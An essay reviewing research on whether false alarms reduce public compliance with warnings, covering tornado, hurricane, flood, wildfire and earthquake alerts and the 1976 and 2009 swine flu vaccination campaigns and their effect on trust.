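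The recorded false alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a tornado alert. Nor did the number of warnings in the county, so the survey does not support the idea of warning fatigue. People who thought the false alarm ratio was ten points higher had about 8% higher odds of saying they had acted, which is the opposite of a cry-wolf effect.

The researchers found this puzzling. Complying with warnings may raise the false alarm ratio that people perceive, because someone who goes down to the basement at every warning has more chances to find out that no tornado came than someone who sleeps through the siren. The survey also gives reason to doubt that people were estimating a ratio at all. Their ratings of accuracy had almost no relationship with their ratings of false alarms, although the two should be near opposites. Those who rated the alerts as more accurate were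 also more likely to act.

False alarms did not seem to make people angry. Respondents rated, on a five-point scale, how often they felt various emotions during a warning and after a false alarm. Relief was 1.6 points higher after a false alarm and gratitude 1.4 points higher, while fear was 1.2 points lower and anger was unchanged. About 58% agreed that a false alarm made them more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions.

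But 55% also agreed that they would look for more information before deciding whether to act, so at least 13% agreed with both statements. Checking worked well in the simulated plant, but it is riskier with a tornado, because even people warned in advance typically have only about 15 minutes.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies with the clearest evidence of a cry-wolf effect compare places, and places with many false alarms differ in other ways. Cho and Kurdzo found that the false alarm ratio rises from about 67% close to a radar to about 76% farther away, where the radar sees storms in less detail. Forecasters also detect fewer tornadoes where radar coverage is poor. Remote areas may also have more mobile homes, fewer basements and longer journeys to hospital, so people there could suffer more casualties even if they trusted the warnings as much as anyone else. The casualty models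 can adjust for only some of these differences.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Lim and colleagues treated going to a safe place and collecting supplies as the same kind of action. Their measure would miss the change if false alarms led people to collect a torch and watch the sky instead of taking shelter. The telephone survey found the largest difference in sheltering, which suggests that people may have made this switch.

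Both surveys depend on what people said they did. Trainor and colleagues called people within a month of the event, but the south-eastern survey asked about a tornado that may have occurred years earlier. Some of the false alarms in a county's five-year record could therefore have come after the behaviour they were supposed to explain. People in both surveys may have exaggerated how cautious they had been, but this would create a false cry-wolf effect only if they did so more in counties with few false alarms.

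County records also don't show reliably how many false alarms each household has experienced. Since October 2007 a tornado warning has covered only the area threatened by a particular storm, and the average warning area has shrunk to about 40% of its former size. Two families in the same county can therefore have quite different histories of false alarms. This kind of measurement error usually makes a real effect look smaller than it is.

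Another possible explanation is that the false alarm ratio hardly varied in the south-east. About 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning in the five years had been false, and few lived where false alarms were uncommon. If compliance falls mostly as the ratio rises from 40% to 70%, a survey of these people could not detect that drop.

However, the narrow range does not fully explain the disagreement. The estimates by Lim and colleagues imply that ten more points multiply the odds of acting by 1.06 in one pair of surveys (margin of error 0.97 to 1.15) and by 1.03 in the other (0.94 to 1.13). Both margins exclude the telephone survey's figure of 0.82. Respondents also came from counties across 12 states, so the result is less likely to reflect a few unusual counties. The earlier estimate probably overstates how much false alarms discourage people from acting, unless the effect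 levels off once most warnings are false or the county records are badly misleading.

A small cry-wolf effect is still plausible, because a slight fall in compliance would be enough to explain the results of the casualty studies. Researchers could detect it more easily by comparing the same places before and after a change in their false alarm ratio, because housing, hospitals and distance from the radar would stay much the same. Forecasters made such a change in 2012.

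### Fewer false alarms and more missed tornadoes

Two further findings support Brooks and Correia's view that a higher warning threshold caused the change. Warnings of severe thunderstorms, which had not faced the same calls for fewer false alarms, changed little or not at all in 2012. The mix of strong and weak tornadoes also changed little, and that change explains less than a tenth of the fall in detection.

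Averages of their annual figures show what happened to tornadoes before and after the change:

| | 2008–2011 | 2013–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning before the tornado began | 66% | 51% |
| Warning only after it began | 9% | 13% |
| No warning at all | 25% | 37% |

The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes a year, so a drop from 66% to 51% means that roughly 180 more of them begin each year without a warning. The warnings that did come in advance also gave less notice, an average of 15.6 minutes from 2012 to 2016 compared with 18.8 minutes from 1986 to 2011. The shorter notice may have mattered less than the increase in unwarned tornadoes, since earlier research that Brooks and Correia cite found little or no further reduction in deaths from lead times beyond 15 minutes.

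Most of the tornadoes that lost their warnings were weak. Forecasters rarely miss the worst ones. In the 1998 to 2017 data that Cho and Kurdzo used, warnings preceded or accompanied 67% of tornadoes in the weakest of six damage categories, 95% in the fourth and all 19 in the highest. Weak tornadoes also cover less ground, with an average path area of about 0.03 square kilometres in the weakest category and almost 6 in the fourth.

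The radar model gives a rough idea of whether the change was worthwhile. If forecasters cut the false alarm ratio by five points, the trade-off Brooks and Correia estimated implies that they would detect 65% of tornadoes instead of 75%. The lower ratio would reduce expected casualties by about 3%. Missing more tornadoes would raise casualties by about 10% if the newly missed ones were as dangerous as average. The two effects would cancel out if those tornadoes were only about three-tenths as dangerous. Most were weak, so the change may have caused few additional deaths on balance or even prevented some. This is consistent with Simmons and Sutter's view that moving the threshold would make little difference to casualties.

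That calculation assumes that false alarms reduce compliance. If the recorded ratio has no effect, as the south-eastern survey suggests, the higher threshold saved people some time sheltering but did not make them safer, and no improvement in compliance offset any casualties from the lost warnings. Lim and colleagues therefore advise forecasters who are undecided about a tornado warning to issue it, though they do not recommend warning of every possible tornado.

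More recent work has focused on the forecasts. In 2025 Holiday, Brooks and colleagues scored the tornado warnings of 2018 for detection and false alarms, and examined them alongside a machine-learning algorithm that estimates the probability of a tornado. Such estimates may help forecasters reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes, and could also support probabilistic warnings. The casualty data in the studies above end in 2017 and the survey data in 2016, and none of these studies compares sheltering in the same places before and after 2012, so they don't show whether people became more willing to take shelter once fewer of their warnings were false.

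## Warnings of hurricanes, floods and earthquakes

Evacuating for a hurricane is a much greater burden than sheltering from a tornado, and the journey can be dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Evacuation Policy* cites reports that more people died in the evacuation for Hurricane Rita than from the storm.

If people resent a false alarm in proportion to the trouble and expense it caused them, the cry-wolf effect should be larger for hurricanes than for tornadoes. But hurricane warnings come a day or more ahead, so people can follow the storm and judge the danger for themselves. This may weaken the effect, which almost disappeared in the simulated chemical plant once people could check whether an alarm was true.

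### Two hurricanes that missed South Carolina

In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered people on the coast to evacuate twice in eight weeks, for Hurricane Bertha in July and Hurricane Fran in September. Early forecasts showed both storms threatening South Carolina, but each came ashore in North Carolina, about 28 hours after the governor's mandatory order. South Carolina had mostly wind damage.

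*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) describes a study, carried out with Susan Cutter less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran, of whether the earlier evacuation for Bertha had put people off leaving for Fran. They interviewed 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach, face to face at the entrances of grocery and discount stores. Of these residents, 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, while 76% had either left both times or stayed both times.

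Those three figures are enough to estimate how many people behaved like the villagers in the fable. Let x be the percentage who left only for Fran and y the percentage who left only for Bertha. Then

x + y = 100 − 76 = 24 and x − y = 60 − 42 = 18,

so x = 21 and y = 3. About 3% of residents left for Bertha and then stayed for Fran, which is one in 14 of those who had left for Bertha. Seven times as many switched the other way. (This assumes that everyone answered for both storms, and a few people may have been in town for only one.)

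People who stayed mostly said that a direct hit seemed unlikely or that the storm would not be severe. Their next most common reason was that their home was safe. Those who left gave several reasons at once. They named the governor's order and media reports about equally often as the main reason, and other reasons included children, pets and work. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and a traffic jam during Bertha led some people to wait. By the time the road cleared, they could see that the storm was heading north, so they never left. A long warning gives people time to wait, although waiting would have been a bad choice if the storm had turned the other way.

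When the interviewers asked about the next hurricane, 48% said their decision would depend on things like the storm's strength and path, about a third said they would leave, and 21% said they would not. (Dow gives this last figure as almost a third in the conclusions.) Only a few of the people who would stay mentioned false alarms, with comments such as "Government leaders cried wolf too often". More of them thought their home was at least as safe as anywhere else, and 81% had stayed for both storms, so few had evacuated for a false alarm. Dow concluded that crying wolf played only a minor role.

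The same study reports a significant loss of credibility for government officials. Between 15% and 18% of people named the Weather Channel, a cable television station, as their most reliable source of information, and only 6–8% named the governor's office. Among those whose next decision would depend on circumstances, fewer than 2% said it would depend on official orders. But nobody had asked these residents about officials before Bertha, so the false alarm may not have caused the low figures. A governor also has to rely on forecasters for the path of a storm, so people could reasonably consult the forecasts directly.

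A larger survey found that officials had more influence than this suggests. *Hurricanes Bertha and Fran in North and South Carolina* (Baker, 1997) reports telephone interviews with 815 residents of the two states in January 1997. In South Carolina, where the survey covered the Myrtle Beach area, 48% of evacuees said they left for Fran because elected officials had advised or ordered it, which was the most common reason. Among those living closest to the sea, 81% of people who had heard that they must leave did so, compared with 44% of those who had heard nothing from officials. Some of that gap may come from memory, since people who left have more reason to remember an order. Having left unnecessarily in an earlier storm was one of several reasons for staying that were each given by fewer than 10%.

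### A comparison with the state that was hit

Neither survey's South Carolina results are enough to show that the false alarm did no harm. Fran was larger and stronger than Bertha throughout its approach, and more people in South Carolina heard that they had to leave (44%, compared with 29% for Bertha). Evacuation would probably have risen for these reasons alone, and might have risen further if Bertha had not been a false alarm.

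Baker's figures for North Carolina provide a comparison, because Hurricane Bertha struck there but not South Carolina. If false alarms make people less willing to evacuate, South Carolinians who left for Bertha should have been less willing to leave for Hurricane Fran than North Carolinians who had also left for Bertha.

| | South Carolina (Bertha missed) | North Carolina (Bertha struck) |
|---|---|---|
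| Left for Bertha | 34% | 44% |
| Left for Fran | 49% | 57% |
| Left for Fran, among those who left for Bertha | 89% | 91% |
| Left for Fran, among those who stayed for Bertha | 29% | 28% |

The two-point gap between the states, 89% versus 91%, has a margin of error of around seven points either way, because the samples included only about 126 Bertha evacuees in one state and 162 in the other. A large cry-wolf effect is therefore unlikely, but an effect as small as those in the tornado studies could have gone undetected.

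One weakness of the comparison is that being hit does not always make people more cautious. Some North Carolinians came through Bertha's 105 mph winds unharmed and may have decided they could sit out the next hurricane. If so, fewer of them responded to Fran than otherwise would have, which would hide a similar drop in South Carolina. The comparison also covers only one false alarm, so it cannot show how a town would respond to repeated unnecessary evacuations. Many American counties have had dozens of false tornado warnings.

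Even so, this is some of the best evidence on protective action that takes substantial effort or money, because it concerns what people did in a real emergency shortly after a false alarm. More than half of the South Carolinians who evacuated for Bertha went outside their own county, and about a quarter paid for a hotel or motel. Most of the Bertha evacuees left again eight weeks later.

### Flood warnings in Japan

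A flood warning is harder to judge afterwards than a hurricane warning, because a river can flood one street and leave the next one dry. A warning that seems false to one person may have been right for somebody a few miles away. *Why it can be hard to warn people about dangers like floods*, an article on communication research in the United States, gives "It's never about flooding where I am" as a typical reaction to a flash-flood warning.

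Two recent Japanese surveys examined whether people who think that many warnings are false do less to protect themselves. Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, studied 419 residents of Chiba Prefecture, near Tokyo, which was under a heavy rain warning during Tropical Storm Yun-yeung in 2023. They compared people who, before the storm, thought a high proportion of warnings were false with people who thought the proportion was low but were otherwise similar in the ways the survey measured. This belief had no significant effect on any kind of protective action. The researchers also used machine learning to look for groups in which the effect was stronger, and found no substantial differences. But a survey of this size could easily miss a small effect.

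The other survey did find that people who believed a larger share of warnings were false alarms were less likely to evacuate. Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026) questioned 997 people in Kyushu, a southern region with heavy rain and frequent flood warnings, for *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*. As in two of the American tornado surveys, the perceived share of false alarms was not significantly related to the recorded share.

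Watanabe and colleagues tested whether the perceived and recorded ratios differed because residents had their own definition of a correct warning. They showed people drawings of six situations, from a rising river to water inside their own home, and asked which would count as a correct warning. Most people chose a river at a hazardous level, or one that had overflowed or broken its levee, so they could consider a warning correct even if the water didn't reach their home. But the two ratios were unrelated whichever definition people used. The researchers suggest two other explanations. Warnings cover a whole municipality while residents look at conditions near home, and people who distrust the authorities may assume that more of their warnings are false.

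If people already distrust warnings and therefore believe that many are false alarms, reducing false alarms would not necessarily make them more willing to leave. Someone who stayed at home during a flood warning also has a motive to say afterwards that the warnings are usually wrong. Lim and colleagues' tornado survey found the opposite pattern, but it has the same weakness because beliefs and past behaviour can each influence the other.

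In four surveys about real warnings, people who perceived a high false alarm ratio took less action in Kyushu and more in the south-eastern United States, with no clear difference in Chiba or in the telephone survey of American tornado counties. The burden of evacuating does not explain this pattern, since the two Japanese surveys had different results. Kyushu has more frequent flood warnings than most of Japan, which might matter, but the surveys also differed in their questions and in the actions they counted.

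When a flood warning in Kyushu turned out to be false, people tended to feel less sad and angry and more pleased and at ease, much like the Americans who reported relief after a false tornado warning. The link between a high perceived false-alarm ratio and staying at home was weaker among people with these positive feelings. Watanabe and colleagues therefore propose that Japanese speakers call a false alarm *suburi*, a practice swing, instead of *karaburi*, a baseball term for a swing and a miss.

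The survey did not test whether calling a false alarm a "practice swing" makes people more likely to evacuate after the next warning. People who trusted Japan's weather agency more were also more likely to feel positive after a false alarm, so their trust may be the reason they kept evacuating. The phrase might not help someone who already distrusts the agency. An experiment could test this by giving residents different explanations after the same false alarm and recording who evacuates the next time.

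### Flood deaths and a false tsunami alarm

Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied the outcomes of the 2018 floods in western Japan, much as Simmons and Sutter had done for tornadoes. Across 127 municipalities, a higher recorded false alarm ratio was associated with more deaths, injuries and non-crop property damage. After adjusting for population, age, the area flooded and the local threshold for issuing warnings, they estimated a 99.7% probability that the relationship with deaths was positive.

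That probability greatly overstates how certain the result is. Japan publishes very little data on false alarms, so the researchers had to give every municipality in a prefecture the same ratio, and they had ratios for only four prefectures. The 127 municipalities therefore have at most four different ratios among them, and anything else that made one prefecture deadlier than another could have produced the result. The researchers also took the ratios from the 2018 floods themselves, assuming that earlier warnings had been about as accurate. Mudslides struck at the same time, and some of the deaths probably had little to do with how people responded to flood warnings. The study is weak evidence of a cry-wolf effect, and better data are needed to test for one.

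Japan has shown that a warning service can reduce false alarms without missing more events. Kotani and colleagues cite official figures in which the false alarm ratio for flood warnings fell from 83% in 2012 to 59% in 2017, while the share of floods with a warning rose from 80% to 95%. Japan's weather agency achieved this partly by using better measures of how rain collects in soil and rivers. Unlike the 2012 change in American tornado warnings, this improvement came from greater forecasting skill, not a higher threshold for issuing warnings, so it would be useful even if false alarms did not reduce trust.

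Earlier Japanese research gives more support to the cry-wolf effect, though most of it concerns what people intend to do, not what they did. Kotani and colleagues describe a survey by Katada and Murasawa of people who had received a tsunami warning after an earthquake near the Kuril Islands in 2006. It found that even a single false alarm could make people less willing to evacuate in future. In the Carolinas, by contrast, one false alarm had no visible effect on what people did. One possible reason for the difference is that some people who told the survey they would stay might still leave if another warning came. Another is that a tsunami can arrive within minutes or hours of the earthquake, so people have little chance to track it as they would a hurricane and may have to rely more on their memory of the last warning.

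An experiment by Oikawa and Katada, which Kotani and colleagues also describe, compared a policy of frequent evacuation advice with one of avoiding false alarms. Frequent advice led more people to evacuate at first, but this advantage faded over time. People who had become used to frequent advice also took its absence as a reason to stay. This was partly reasonable, since silence is better evidence of safety when a service warns at the slightest sign of danger, but it means that people may stay when the service misses an event.

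### Accurate alerts that moved fewer people

A falling response to repeated warnings can look like a cry-wolf effect even when the danger is real. On 2 February 2024, wildfires broke out around Valparaíso in Chile and killed 137 people. Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025), in *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, used records from 580,000 phones to see how people moved after the authorities sent evacuation alerts. They counted the phones connected to each mobile tower every 15 minutes and compared each count with the count at the same time on normal days.

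The first alert went out at 16:45. Within an hour and a half, the number of connected phones had fallen by about 80%. It returned to its usual level around midnight. The authorities sent more alerts the next day, starting at 10:45, but far fewer people seem to have moved.

The researchers used an index that compares the current number of phones, n, with the normal number, b:

index = (n − b) ÷ (n + b).

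The index is 0 when the number is normal and −1 when no phones are left. An index of −0.47, for instance, means that about 36% of the usual phones remained. Converting the lowest averages in this way gives approximate figures for each kind of area:

| Social and economic level of area | First day, areas without an alert | First day, areas with an alert | Second day, after new alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
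| Low | 36% | 7% | Above normal |
| Medium | 28% | 11% | 67% |
| High | 10% | 4% | 60% |

(The 67% is not significantly different from normal.)

Elejalde and colleagues suggest that alert fatigue may explain the weak response on the second day. The messages warned of a real and deadly fire, so the drop is not the usual cry-wolf effect.

Another explanation for the weak response on the second day is that people learned less from an alert than they had the day before, because by then everybody knew about the fires and many could see where the smoke was. The response was also weak in communities that received their first alert that day, and people there could not have grown tired of messages to their own phones. The researchers treat the fit of their statistical model as further evidence of fatigue, since it explained 29% to 43% of the variation in movement on the first day and only about 3%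 on the second. But a model of how people respond to alerts will explain little whenever people respond little, whatever the reason.

False alarms may have played a part. The table shows that many people left areas that received no alert on the first day. Many of them presumably came home to find their street untouched and may have felt they had fled for nothing, although the warning was accurate for the places it named. To separate this effect from fatigue, researchers would need to compare people who received the same number of messages but differed in whether their neighbourhood burned.

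The phone counts come from only one company, with 28% of the market. Fire damage or an overloaded network could also have disconnected phones whose owners had not moved, which would have exaggerated the first day's response and therefore the difference between the two days. The counts also can't distinguish returning residents from emergency workers in an area on the second day, though the researchers think residents far outnumbered the others.

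### A dated forecast of an earthquake

Hurricane and flood warnings come from agencies that issue them every year, but in 1990 much of the central United States prepared for an earthquake because of one man's forecast. Iben Browning was a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology who sold a newsletter and gave paid lectures on climate. He gave a 50% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 would strike the area around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2 or 3 December, give or take two days. He theorized that unusually strong tides in the Earth's crust would set off faults already under strain. Huge earthquakes had struck the same area in 1811 and 1812, so the danger was real.

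Nearly all seismologists rejected Iben Browning's forecast of a 1990 earthquake, and no earthquake came. *Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) documents how little their rejection affected people's behaviour. Missouri homeowners spent nearly $22 million on adding earthquake cover to their insurance. On 3 December, up to 40,000 of the state's pupils missed school, and about 30 television and radio vans waited in the small town of New Madrid.

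A single quiet day cannot refute a forecast of 50%, but Browning had said more than that. There were similar forecasts for Tokyo and for a fault in California, each with a probability of about one half. A supporter, David Stewart, worked out that at least one of the three earthquakes was 87% likely, which is what three independent chances of one half give:

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875.

All three places stayed quiet, which had only about a one in eight chance of happening if Browning was right but was almost certain if the seismologists were right. The outcome was about eight times more likely under the seismologists' view, so people had good reason to trust Browning less afterwards. Browning was also nearly certain that a major earthquake would strike somewhere in a broad band of northern latitudes around that date. But according to Spence and colleagues, the official catalogue shows no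 earthquake of magnitude 6 or more anywhere in the world between 25 November and 10 December.

It matters more whether people also lost trust in the seismologists, who had said that the forecast was baseless. The public could easily have confused them with Browning, because official bodies took sensible precautions even while scientists dismissed the forecast that prompted them. The National Guards of Missouri and Arkansas held earthquake drills, and the earthquake research centre at Memphis State University sent out 10,000 preparedness kits. Sellers of a $39 video of Browning then used the drills as evidence for his forecast, advertising the video as the interview that had led the National Guards to order them.

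The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day for earthquake cover in Missouri before 3 December and about 50 a day afterwards. This drop is not enough to establish a cry-wolf effect, because the predicted date had passed and many of the people who wanted cover had already bought it. If people had lost trust, demand would have fallen below its level before anyone had heard of Browning, or they would have responded less to a later warning from seismologists, and these figures do not cover either.

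The failed forecast may even have left the region safer. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *December 3, 1990* credits Browning with making people more aware of earthquakes and better prepared for them, though it gives no measurements. The claim is plausible because an emergency kit or family plan made for 3 December 1990 would still have been useful in an earthquake years later, whereas evacuating for a hurricane that misses gives people only practice for the next storm.

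## Public health alerts

Disease warnings are harder to judge than Browning's earthquake prediction, because an outbreak can arrive and be much milder than the authorities feared. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* explains that a pandemic is defined by how far a new virus has spread, not how many people it kills. A pandemic warning can therefore be correct even if hardly anyone in a particular town becomes seriously ill, but people there may still remember it as a false alarm.

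The response to a health alert can also change the outcome, since vaccination and handwashing may help keep an outbreak mild. In rare cases, a vaccine can cause a lasting illness even if the disease it protects against never arrives, whereas a family that shelters from a tornado that never comes loses only a few minutes. In the cost-loss model, this harm is part of C, the cost of protection, and nobody knows its full size when a vaccination programme begins. People who refuse the next vaccine may have stopped believing the warnings, or they may believe the warnings but fear the vaccine.

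### The swine flu that did not spread

In February 1976, the US Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a new influenza virus in army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 pandemic virus. Sencer and Millar (2006) describe what followed in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. Both men were insiders, and Sencer, the CDC's director, lost his job soon after the programme ended, so their account is partly a defence.

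Blood tests showed that the virus had spread among more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding towns. In March an advisory committee concluded that a pandemic was possible. People under 50 had no antibodies to the virus, and for once there was time to make a vaccine before the next flu season. The decision was also urgent because manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, had just finished that year's supply. They would normally now slaughter the roosters, and then could not restart production for several months.

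One committee member wanted to stockpile the vaccine, but the CDC recommended offering it to the whole population. Its memo to the health secretary argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". The memo used cost-loss reasoning with money as the only cost. The $137 million budget was modest, at about $3 for each person eventually vaccinated. President Gerald Ford announced the programme at a press conference with Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, who had developed the two polio vaccines.

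Manufacturers then refused to release the vaccine until the government agreed to cover injury claims. Sencer and Millar believe this made the public suspect that something was wrong with the vaccine. Even so, the programme vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks. During those weeks, doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, among vaccinated people. Early figures suggested that the syndrome was about seven times as common among them as among unvaccinated people, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*. Officials halted the programme on 16 December, when the virus had still not spread beyond Fort Dix.

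Sencer and Millar argue that officials were right to put protection first, because a virus that was already spreading might have moved faster than any vaccination campaign. Edwin Kilbourne, a virologist who advised the government at the time, also defends immediate vaccination in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. But making the vaccine and injecting it were separate decisions. Manufacturing had to start in the spring, when little was known, and its main cost was money. The risk of side effects came only with the injections, which began months later. The absence of cases over the summer was weak evidence of safety, because the 1918 virus had also caused an outbreak in the spring and did not spread widely until late summer. Their continued absence by the autumn was stronger evidence. Officials could have set a low threshold for making the vaccine and a higher one for using it, although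 they would have risked starting vaccination too late. Sencer and Millar acknowledge that the president's involvement made the programme harder to change or stop.

*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals* also links the episode to a lasting loss of public confidence and lasting effects on people's willingness to seek vaccination. It is hard to know how much of this was due to the false alarm, because within a few months Americans learned that the pandemic had not come, that the vaccine might have paralysed people, and that critics thought the whole programme was political.

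### The pandemic that was milder than feared

The 2009 virus, another H1N1 influenza that the press called swine flu, did spread. Nine countries had reported infections by 29 April, and 74 had confirmed cases by 11 June, when the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. Some European governments had already signed vaccine contracts that took effect when a pandemic was declared. France ordered 94 million doses for 65 million people, according to *Likely Correlation between Sources of Information and Acceptability*. In many countries, much of the vaccine arrived after infections had peaked. By the time WHO declared the pandemic over in August 2010, countries had reported 18,449 deaths among laboratory-confirmed cases, according to *Factors Affecting Acceptance and Intention to Receive Pandemic Influenza A H1N1 Vaccine*.

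Two months earlier, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), a body of national parliamentarians from 47 countries, had said that the danger had been "vastly overrated by WHO" and that health authorities had wasted large sums and frightened people without good reason (PACE, 2010). Its conclusions came from *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, a report by the British politician Paul Flynn (2010). Flynn raised the possibility that drug companies had influenced the decisions, and criticised WHO for refusing to name the members of its emergency committee. He also cited experts who said that WHO could declare a pandemic so early only because it had dropped severity from its criteria in May 2009. WHO denied having changed the definition. In 2011 an independent review set up by WHO reported no evidence of commercial influence on WHO's decisions, but criticised WHO's secrecy about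 the committee.

The parliamentarians were judging severity before anyone could measure it well. Flynn's report cites WHO's view that reliable estimates of deaths would not be available until a year or two after the pandemic ended. Researchers led by the CDC later estimated that about 284,000 people died worldwide in the first year, roughly 15 times the confirmed count but still far fewer than governments had prepared for. The pandemic declaration was technically correct, but many forecasts of severity were too high.

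Vaccination can explain little of the mild outcome of the 2009 swine flu pandemic in countries where few people were vaccinated. Sweden vaccinated about 60% of its population, and *A Dialogue about Vaccine Side Effects* cites an official estimate that this saved around 60 lives. The vaccine, Pandemrix, caused narcolepsy, a chronic disorder of sleep and wakefulness, in some recipients, mostly children and young adults. The Swedish state has accepted that the vaccine caused about 440 cases.

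### Belief in exaggeration came first

Many people in Britain already thought the authorities were exaggerating the threat of swine flu at the start of the pandemic, so its mild outcome was not what convinced them. *Who is sceptical about emerging public health threats?* (Rubin, Finn and colleagues, 2015) combined 39 telephone surveys, with 42,420 respondents in total, from May 2009 to February 2010. Overall, 55% agreed that "too much fuss" was being made about swine flu and 34% disagreed. The belief was common even in the first surveys, before anyone in the United Kingdom had died of the disease. Among those who either agreed or disagreed, the share who agreed varied between 47% and 71%, with some dips around the peaks of infection.

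A single survey in 2010 would have found the same widespread belief, and researchers could easily have blamed it on the mild outcome. Some of the doubt may have come from earlier scares such as bird flu, but Rubin and colleagues did not test this. They found that people who knew somebody with swine flu were less likely to complain of too much fuss. Those who did complain tended to think they knew a lot about the outbreak, though they answered fewer factual questions correctly. The government's leaflets and advertisements made no detectable difference. Each survey questioned different people, and only about one in ten of those contacted took part, so the results show how common the belief was but not who changed their mind.

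For *Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions*, Bangerter, Krings and colleagues (2012) surveyed the same 602 residents of French-speaking Switzerland in spring 2009 and again a year later. Trust, rated on a five-point scale, fell in seven of eight institutions, most of all in WHO, the pharmaceutical industry and medical organisations. By the second survey, 79% believed that the media had exaggerated the risk, and 67% felt that the government had pressed people too hard to get vaccinated.

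The first survey was about bird flu, because the researchers had planned it before swine flu appeared. To account for this, in 2010 they asked half the people about bird flu again and the other half about swine flu, and found no difference in trust between the halves. It is harder to rule out the effect of accusations that WHO's advisers had conflicts of interest, which reached the media in early 2010, shortly before the second survey. Bangerter and colleagues suggest that these accusations may explain why trust in WHO and the drug industry fell together. Many respondents doubted the government's motives as well as its competence. About 44% thought it had exaggerated the crisis to use up its stocks of Tamiflu, an antiviral drug, and 38% thought it had hidden relevant facts. The institutions might have lost less trust if people had believed the overestimate was honest.

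Trust can also fall when a pandemic is as serious as officials warned. Melchinger, Omer and colleagues (2025), in *Change in confidence in public health entities among US adults between 2020–2024*, found that Americans' confidence in the CDC fell by 26% between February 2020 and June 2022, during COVID-19, and had not fully recovered by 2024. A fall in trust during a health emergency is therefore poor evidence of a cry-wolf effect by itself. To separate the effect of the 2009 warnings from other causes, the Swiss study would have needed a similar population that had not received them, which would have been almost impossible to find.

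People whose trust had fallen might still act on the next warning. *Intentions to Perform Non-Pharmaceutical Protective Behaviors during Influenza Outbreaks in Sweden* (Timpka, Spreco and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 443 Swedish adults in early 2012, after the narcolepsy cases had become public. Half reported high trust in official information about influenza. In a severe outbreak, 85% strongly intended to use soap or disinfectant (77% in a mild one), 29% to avoid public transport (23%) and 11% to stay at home while healthy (9%).

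Trust in official sources did not predict who intended to stay at home. Whether people felt able to do so and how much they worried about missing work mattered much more. The low figures for staying at home therefore need not reflect distrust, because many people can't easily miss work even when they believe a warning. One survey cannot show whether intentions to stay at home had weakened since 2009, and people may not act as they intend.

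### Vaccination during and after the pandemic

Most French adults refused the pandemic vaccine before they could know how the pandemic would turn out. *Low Acceptability of A/H1N1 Pandemic Vaccination in French Adult Population* (Schwarzinger, Flicoteaux and colleagues, 2010) reports that only 17% of 2,253 adults surveyed in November 2009 had been vaccinated or intended to be. *Influenza vaccination coverage against seasonal and pandemic influenza and their determinants* suggests that uptake was low because people doubted that the disease was severe, worried about a vaccine that regulators had fast-tracked, and had to go to mass vaccination centres instead of their own doctors.

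Uptake of the pandemic vaccine varied widely among countries that received the same WHO declaration. In surveys reported in *Attitudes of the General Public and General Practitioners in Five Countries* (Blank, Bonnelye and colleagues, 2012), adult uptake that winter was 11% to 13% in France, Germany, Mexico and China, and 41% in the United States. In Sweden, uptake was about 60%. Given these differences, national campaigns and local attitudes must have mattered a great deal.

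People's behaviour the next winter is the better test of a cry-wolf effect. *Trends in seasonal influenza vaccine coverage of target groups in France* (Verger, Fressard and colleagues, 2018) used pharmacy records from a permanent sample of about 805,000 people to track vaccination against seasonal flu. These records do not depend on memory, though a few people may collect a vaccine and never use it. The first two columns below give the estimated change in uptake from one season to the next, and multiplying them gives the overall change since the winter before the pandemic.

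| Group | 2008/09 to 2009/10 | 2009/10 to 2010/11 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 or over | +5% | −12% | −8% |
| Under 65 with diabetes | +6% | −19% | −14% |
| Under 65 with respiratory disease | +9% | −25% | −18% |
| Under 65 with heart failure or valve disease | +9% | −16% | −8% |

Uptake fell in 2010/11 partly because it had been unusually high during the pandemic. But it had been rising before 2009, so even the overall figures may understate the damage. After the fall, uptake stayed low until the records end in 2015/16.

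Two smaller French studies found less of a decline in vaccination. Caillé-Brillet, Raude and colleagues (2013), in *Trends in influenza vaccination behaviours*, followed 1,451 people and found that vaccination fell among those with no special risk from flu, but not clearly among the at-risk groups. A telephone survey in January 2011, reported in *Influenza vaccination coverage one year after the A(H1N1) influenza pandemic, France, 2010-2011* (2012), found no significant fall in the target groups. Samples this small can miss a drop of around a tenth, so the pharmacy records, which cover many more people, deserve more weight.

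General attitudes to vaccination in France worsened sharply between 2005 and 2010. In *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination*, Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys and found that the share of people with unfavourable views of vaccination was 8.5% in 2000, 9.6% in 2005 and 38.2% in 2010. Half of the critics in 2010 mentioned the swine flu vaccine. Even if none of them objected to any other vaccine, the remaining critics would make up about 19% of the population, twice the share in 2005.

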